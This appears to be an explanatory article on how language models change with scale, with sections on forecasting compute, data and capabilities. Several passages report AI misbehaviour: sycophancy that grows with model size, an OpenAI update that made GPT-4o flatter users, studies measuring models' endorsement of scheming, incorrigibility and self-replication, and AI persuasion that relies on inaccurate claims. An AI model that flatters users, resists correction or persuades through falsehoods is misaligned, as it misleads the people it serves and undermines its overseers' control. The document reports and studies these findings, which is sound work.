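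A related experiment suggests that larger models memorise more even when they are trained to fill gaps in text. In fill-in-the-middle training, a decoder learns to generate a missing stretch from the text on both sides. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compared this with ordinary left-to-right training and found that a 3-billion-parameter model memorised more than a 1-billion-parameter one under both methods.

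### Common falsehoods and flattery

A model that imitates human writing well will also imitate human mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model tested answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

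Larger models were generally less truthful in all the families tested. The largest GPT-Neo-type model was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. The largest GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged accuracy, with 58% of its answers true, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

Two features of the test make this trend look worse than it is. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful, and smaller models gave more uninformative answers. They also wrote over half the questions by trying them on the largest GPT-3 and discarding those it reliably got right, which puts that model at a disadvantage. Neither feature explains the whole trend. Larger models also did worse when they only had to choose between true and false answers, and the trend appeared in the GPT-Neo family, which wasn't used to select the questions. On similarly worded questions without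 a misconception, larger models did better, as they usually do.

(One of the families, UnifiedQA, starts from T5 and so from pretraining on hidden text. Its answers were the most often true and the least informative, but its developers had fine-tuned it to answer questions, which may explain both.)

These results are for models from 2019 to 2021. In OpenAI's later GPT-4 report, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and most of the improvement came from post-training. This fits Lin and colleagues' prediction that changing the training objective would help more than adding scale.

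Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, found a similar trend in sycophancy, or flattery. They had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions from invented users who first described themselves and their views. Larger models more often gave the answer the user would agree with, and the largest did so more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and about language research. Base models already showed this tendency, and reinforcement learning from human preferences did not remove it.

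Post-training can also make a model more sycophantic without changing its size. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users excessively, and blamed changes to how it had rewarded the model in training. A trend across the 2022 models therefore can't predict how sycophantic a new chatbot will be.

### Tasks that got worse and then recovered

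The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes the eleven winners. One task was to give a famous quotation with a different last word, and larger models were more likely to give the original ending. Another redefined a mathematical symbol, and models kept using the usual meaning.

Many of these trends reversed at greater scale. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters on the eleven tasks. The largest used about five times the training compute of the largest model in the contest. As scale increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, improved on one, and kept getting worse on only four. Adding a worked example to the prompt helped further.

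Their explanation is that each of these tasks contains an easier, wrong task. A small model can do neither, so it guesses. A medium-sized model learns the wrong one, such as finishing the quotation, and scores below chance. A large enough model follows the instruction. GPT-4 later succeeded at another of the winning tasks, which involves judging whether a bet was sensible when its outcome was misleading.

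A downward trend over a few model sizes is weak evidence about the next size. Recovery isn't guaranteed either, because the explanation requires the correct answer to eventually become the more natural one to predict. If most web pages repeat a superstition, a model that gets better at predicting the web may never give the true answer.

### Risks that rise and risks that do not

Most of the studies above used models that other people had trained. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained their own: 255 decoders, 85 on each of three text collections, with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. They wanted to know how the gap between two kinds of test changes with scale, and described it with a ratio of errors:

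G(F) = (error on the test of interest) / (error on the baseline test) = γ × F^Δβ

F is the training compute, γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ describes how the gap changes with compute. If Δβ is positive, the test of interest improves more slowly than the baseline and the gap widens. For example, with Δβ = 0.01, a hundredfold increase in compute increases the ratio by about 5%.

For AI risk, Held and colleagues took 154 sets of questions from Perez and colleagues and sorted them into five clusters. They measured the average probability that a model gave to the answer matching the risky behaviour. It rose with compute for self-improvement, influence over others and self-replication. It did not consistently rise for scheming or for incorrigibility, which means resisting correction. The table gives the change in percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute:

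| Training text | Scheming | Incorrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| CommonPile (openly licensed text) | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| DCLM (filtered web pages) | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Nemotron-CC (web pages and rewritten text) | +0.02 | −0.39 |

The team used one recipe at every size, so this is the cleanest evidence that scale affects risks unevenly. The split appeared with all three collections, though it was mild with CommonPile. Held and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes risks tied to capability and influence more likely by default, while adversarial risks would need some further pressure to emerge.

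That conclusion is much broader than the data support. The changes in the table are at most 0.8 points over the whole range. The largest training budget was less than a 300,000th of Llama 3.1 405B's, and models that small can't scheme in any practical sense. The questions measure which statements a model endorses, which may have little to do with how it behaves as an agent with tools and a goal. Held and colleagues also tested only base models, which leaves out reinforcement learning, one obvious source of the further pressure they mention.

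### Persuasion

Among dangerous abilities, persuasion is the one where the separate effects of size and post-training are best measured. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, then compared their opinions with those of a control group. The researchers trained some of the open models for chat themselves, using the same 100,000 example conversations, so that these models differed mainly in pretraining.

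| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, identical post-training | 1.83 |
| Ten times the compute, developers' own post-training | 0.32 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Prompt to supply facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion, open models | 2.32 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o against an older one | 3.50 |
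| Personalising the arguments | 0.43 |

Scale helps when everything else stays fixed. Llama 3.1 405B took about 50 times as much compute as the 8-billion-parameter version. Based on the first row, that adds about 3 points to the persuasive effect. Choosing the smaller model's replies for persuasiveness raised its effect by about the same amount, from 6 points to 9, and made it as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Limiting access to the largest models would therefore not keep persuasive AI away from people with modest resources. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

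*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), from a related team, compared several frontier models with human persuaders, who competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues, and all had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
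|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

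The AI's lead over human debaters seems to come from how much it writes. It sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people were poor at noticing the inaccurate ones.

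Greater scale does not by itself make a model write faster, and GPT-2 could already write faster than any debater. Since then, models seem to have become able to fill a long reply with relevant claims. The experiment doesn't show how much of that change came from pretraining, because the frontier models differed in both size and post-training.

Most of the AI's effect on opinions also wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, when the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. The participants were paid volunteers who talked for around 14 minutes, so a campaign that has to win people's attention first would probably achieve less.

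### Cybersecurity and biology

The best evidence in cybersecurity that general training raised a dangerous ability comes from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It could find serious unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks that used them. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had nearly always failed to write working attacks when Anthropic tried it on the Firefox browser. Anthropic reported that it had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for these tasks, and that the ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

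Anthropic then withheld the model from general release, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. It gave access to selected companies and maintainers of important software so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic had a much stronger case for caution because it had working attacks, whereas OpenAI had feared misuse that it could not yet demonstrate.

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview supports the claim that a model can develop an attacker's abilities without anyone aiming for them, but it doesn't show how much a bigger base model contributed. Mythos Preview belongs to a family of larger models than its predecessors. However, general training also includes post-training, and reinforcement learning on ordinary programming teaches much of what an attacker needs, such as reading unfamiliar code and trying again after a failure.

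The evidence in biology is less conclusive. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. This was a precaution based on tests of a finished model, and it did not establish how much real help the model gave or which part of its training was responsible.

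The method used to study persuasion would also suit cybersecurity and biology. A laboratory could take base models of several sizes trained with one recipe, give them identical post-training, and test them on the same tasks in each field. Adding masked diffusion models with matching loss would show whether the training objective affects these abilities, which none of the experiments above can show.

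## Forecasts built on scaling trends

A forecast of what language models will be able to do in a few years takes three steps:

1. Project the inputs, meaning the compute and text that developers will use and how efficiently they will use them.
2. Convert the inputs into a loss or a score on a capability index.
3. Convert the loss or score into abilities, such as passing an exam or doing a researcher's job.

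OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 largely avoided the first step, because OpenAI had already chosen the model's compute and training method. Anyone forecasting further ahead has to guess both. The second step depends on a fitted exponent and floor. The third depends on the relation between loss and task performance, which changes with post-training.

### Training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval: 4- to 6-fold), doubling every 5.2 months. The uncertainty compounds over time. Over five years, compute would grow about 1,000-fold at the low end of the interval and about 7,800-fold at the high end.

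Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.49 times as much computing power each year, so training compute grows about 5.2-fold a year. If costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, the successor to a $1 billion training run today would cost $150 billion in four years.

Chip supply sets another limit. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training run grows 5-fold a year while the world's capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of that capacity doubles every year, from 1% to 16% in four years. The leading laboratories still have some room to expand. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

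Training runs have also been getting longer, by a factor of about 1.4 each year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier models to reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would drop from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless developers added chips faster. Epoch AI still expects the main trends to continue through 2030.

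### The supply of text

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, and put the supply at about 10 trillion tokens. Qwen3's developers have since used 36 trillion, so the supply estimate was far too low.

Epoch AI explained the mistake when it revised the forecast in 2024. The first estimate had assumed that good training text was about half web pages and half curated sources, such as books and scientific papers. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated text, which raised the estimated supply about fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues found that models can be trained on the same text more than once with little harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

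The 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, first posted in 2022) estimates the supply of training text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It predicts that the largest training sets will match that supply between 2026 and 2032.

Even a large error in the estimated supply of training data would not much change the forecast of when it runs out. Semafor reported in 2024 that training sets were growing by 200% a year, according to Epoch AI's director, while the amount of data on the internet grew by 7%. When training sets triple every year, a supply ten times as large lasts only about two years longer.

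When developers run out of text also depends on how they use it. If they follow the Chinchilla ratio, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 100 times the compute of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known run. If training compute grows 5 times a year, the largest runs would reach that size in just under three years. If developers train smaller models on more text, they reach the limit sooner.

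Language models would keep improving for a while after developers ran out of new text. Epoch AI calculates that training larger models on the same 300 trillion tokens could deliver gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before levelling off. Developers can also generate synthetic text, train on images and video, or find methods that extract more from each token. Masked diffusion models may be one such method, because they keep benefiting from repeated text for longer than autoregressive models do.

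### Getting more from the same compute

Better training methods let a developer reach the same loss with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, compute becomes 2.83 times as effective each year.

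*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two similar figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4-fold a year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the falling cost of hardware, which left about 3-fold a year.

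The agreement is only partly reassuring because Ho and colleagues measured the compute needed to train a model, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running one. A developer can cut running costs by training a small model for longer, which may take more training compute.

Forecasters often multiply raw compute by efficiency to get effective compute. With the central estimates, effective compute grows by a factor of 5 × 2.83, or about 14, in one year. The table also shows the product of the two intervals' low ends and the product of their high ends.

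| Case | Raw compute per year | Compute needed halves every | Effective compute after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 times | 14 months | 7.2 times | 52 times | 20,000 times |
| Central | 5 times | 8 months | 14 times | 200 times | 570,000 times |
| High | 6 times | 5 months | 32 times | 1,000 times | 32 million times |

(Both inputs are unlikely to be at the same end of their intervals, so the low and high rows exaggerate the uncertainty.)

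The second step of the forecast shrinks this spread. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, two years of growth would remove 61% of the reducible loss in the central case, 51% in the low case and 71% in the high case. Growth in raw compute alone would remove 44%. The third step can widen the spread again, because a small difference in loss may determine whether a model passes the threshold for a task.

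Multiplying the two growth rates assumes they are independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, another 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, gives good reason to doubt this. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small models, they could account for less than a 10-fold gain. Innovations described in other papers accounted for less than a further 10-fold gain.

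Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers (the architecture behind both GPT and BERT) at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. By extrapolating to larger models, they accounted for a gain of about 6,930 times. This conflicts with Sharma and Kaplan's view that the two architectures differ by a roughly constant factor.

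*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might multiply efficiency by 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If compute stopped growing, part of the apparent progress in algorithms would stop too. Davidson thinks this distorts companies' own figures only slightly, because companies probably measure efficiency every few months, and compute changes little in that time.

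Estimates that end in 2023 also miss recent methods. In a comment on *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, one of the researchers behind the scale-dependence paper points out that it and Ho and colleagues' paper both leave out reinforcement learning and newer optimisers. *My picture of the present in AI* includes a guess that algorithms now account for 60% to 80% of AI progress. With raw compute growing 5-fold a year, a 60% share would require efficiency to improve about 11-fold a year, far more than any of the three estimates above. Either those estimates are out of date or the guess includes improvements that they leave out.

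### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish posted on X that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and some with far less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish credited much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms.

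The disclosure surprised people who estimate compute from outside. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov writes that he had guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the initial training of Claude Opus 4 models, and now thinks some Opus models are below 10²⁶ FLOP. He adds that the word "most" in the disclosure means the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. According to the post that started the discussion, McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, so a large hidden stage of post-training can't explain the low number.

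A forecast based on compute would have been right about OpenAI but wrong about Anthropic. Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, and growth of 5-fold a year would raise that to about 10²⁷ by 2026. GPT-6 Astra used nearly that much, according to New York Times figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Most of the Claude models from 2026 used less than a tenth as much, yet Anthropic's best models score about the same as OpenAI's on capability indices.

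Laws that rely on compute have the same weakness. 机器之心 notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model. A company that becomes more efficient can build a more capable model that falls below the threshold. 机器之心 also reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer would still need a great deal of compute for experiments and synthetic data, which a threshold for single runs doesn't count.

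Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. That would cover more models for now, but if the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about 27 months of that decline. International agreements that monitor large computing clusters face a similar problem. Nesov replies that the most dangerous abilities may still need more than 10²⁶ FLOP, even with the newest methods.

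### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) is the best-known long-range forecast based on compute. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford it.

The estimates are anchored to biology. The low anchor is the computation a human brain performs in its first 30 years, about 10²⁴ operations if it performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ a second. The high anchor is all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Three anchors in between assume a neural network that runs on roughly as much compute as a brain. They differ in how long the network must act before it receives feedback on its performance, since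 slower feedback means training takes more compute. A further anchor uses the size of the human genome.

Cotra gave each anchor a probability and combined these probabilities with projections of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress. The resulting median date was around 2050.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected on philosophical grounds in 2021 that brains and evolution use computation so differently from a training program that their totals are a poor guide to how much the program needs. An engineer can't work out how much fuel an aeroplane will burn from how much energy a bird uses. A practical difficulty is that the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, which would take 24 years to cross if compute grew fivefold a year, so the median depends heavily on how much weight each anchor gets.

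Taken at face value, the low anchor has already failed, because PaLM passed 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 without transforming the economy. Cotra had given this anchor only 5% of the weight, however. A more serious error was Cotra's projection for algorithms, which had the compute requirement halving every two to three years. Over six years, that rate reduces the requirement by a factor of 4 to 8, whereas halving every eight months reduces it by a factor of 512. In 2022 Cotra brought the median forward to about 2040. The framework made it possible to identify and replace the mistaken input, which is harder with a bare guess at a date.

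### The direct approach

In Epoch AI's *The Direct Approach*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) based their forecast on a model's loss instead of on comparisons with biology. They asked how much text a model could write before a reader could tell that no human had written it. They argued that a model could do a scientist's work if its writing could pass for a scientist's over the length of a whole paper.

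The calculation starts from an ideal reader who knows the true probabilities of human text as well as the model's:

1. On human text, each token adds on average the model's reducible loss, L − L∞, to the logarithm of the odds that a human wrote it.
2. A reader who starts undecided and wants odds of 9 to 1 needs a total of log 9, or about 2.2.
3. The number of tokens needed is therefore K ≈ 2.2/(L − L∞).

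The method can't be applied directly to BERT, which doesn't assign a probability to a whole text. For Chinchilla, the refitted formula gives a reducible loss of 0.156, so an ideal reader would need about 14 tokens to tell the model's text from human text. For the reader to need 5,000 tokens, the length of a paper, the reducible loss would have to be 0.00044, about 355 times lower.

Human readers are much less observant than the ideal one, so Barnett and Besiroglu include a factor for how many times more text a person needs. Extending the refitted formula shows how much depends on that factor:

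| Text a human needs, relative to the ideal reader | Training compute for a 5,000-token paper (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The same amount | 10³⁸ |
| 10 times as much | 3 × 10³² |
| 100 times as much | 7 × 10²⁶ |

The last figure is below the reported compute of GPT-6 Astra, and the first is about a hundred billion times that compute. Nobody knows the factor well enough to choose between them. Using the original Chinchilla constants in the formula would also make the first figure more than 1,000 times higher.

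Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper limit, since there may be ways to build a capable system with less compute than it takes to imitate human text almost perfectly. Reinforcement learning appears to be one such way. OpenAI's models began producing important mathematical results while their predictions of text were still far from perfect. Such results are consistent with an upper limit, but the limit then gives little idea of when an ability will arrive.

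The argument also assumes that imitation is enough. The scaling formula predicts average loss on web text, which a model can reduce a great deal by learning common phrases and formats. The few tokens that contain a paper's new idea hardly affect this average, though the paper's value depends on them.

### How past forecasts turned out

Forecasts of benchmark scores have often been too low. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they predicted 12.7%, but the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% on MMLU a year later, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Scores have since come close to about 93%, the practical limit because some questions contain errors, so MMLU is no longer useful for testing forecasts.

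The claim that pretraining had stalled was also a poor forecast. In November 2024 Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. At a conference the next month, he compared training data to a fossil fuel and said that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end". This fitted OpenAI's released models at the time, but in 2026 their losses began to fall quickly. Sutskever also argued that developers would need new methods, and the gains from reinforcement learning support that.

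Forecasts of the number of very large models are hard to check because most laboratories keep their compute secret. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that outsiders may have been counting some models that fall below this threshold. An early sign was Anthropic's statement, relayed by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, though Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger.

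Some forecasts have predicted faster progress on practical work than has occurred. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared predicted task lengths with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He made the predictions by converting models' capability-index scores into METR time horizons at an 80% success rate. The prediction for the best model available in September 2026 was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data on its own research work implied about 12 minutes and Google's about 9. For matched models the gap was smaller, but still 33-fold at OpenAI and 41-fold at Google. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, overshot by more than 100-fold.

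Naam attributes the gap to the tasks, because a benchmark needs problems that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier. This convincingly explains a large gap, although the exact multiples depend on how each company sampled and judged its work. Some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic. The comparison still shows a weakness in the third step of the forecasts. Forecasters extrapolated the index successfully, but then assumed that a high score meant long, reliable work in an office.

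### Expert opinion

In early 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academic researchers. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

A smaller panel, made up of 12 experts and chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, has since reached a similar view (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks it is running short of new, high-quality data and becoming too expensive. It expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Anthropic's disclosure about its compute fits that expectation, though falling losses at Anthropic and OpenAI show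 that any data shortage has not yet stopped pretraining from improving.

Opinion among close observers changed quickly in 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, but in November he wrote that AI would match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He based this largely on AI's progress in mathematics. Ege Erdil, one of the researchers behind the eight-month estimate, remained more cautious in a debate that month. He gave a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

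Experts can consider factors that trend lines leave out, such as whether skill at mathematics will carry over to running a research programme. Patel and Erdil had access to much the same measurements, so their disagreement is mostly about that third step. But survey answers are hard to interpret when the question is unclear. In early 2025, "current approaches" might or might not have included the reinforcement learning that drove much of the later progress, so both sides could claim that events had proved them right. Erdil's forecast of 20% by 2029 is more useful because it gives a date when people can begin to check it.
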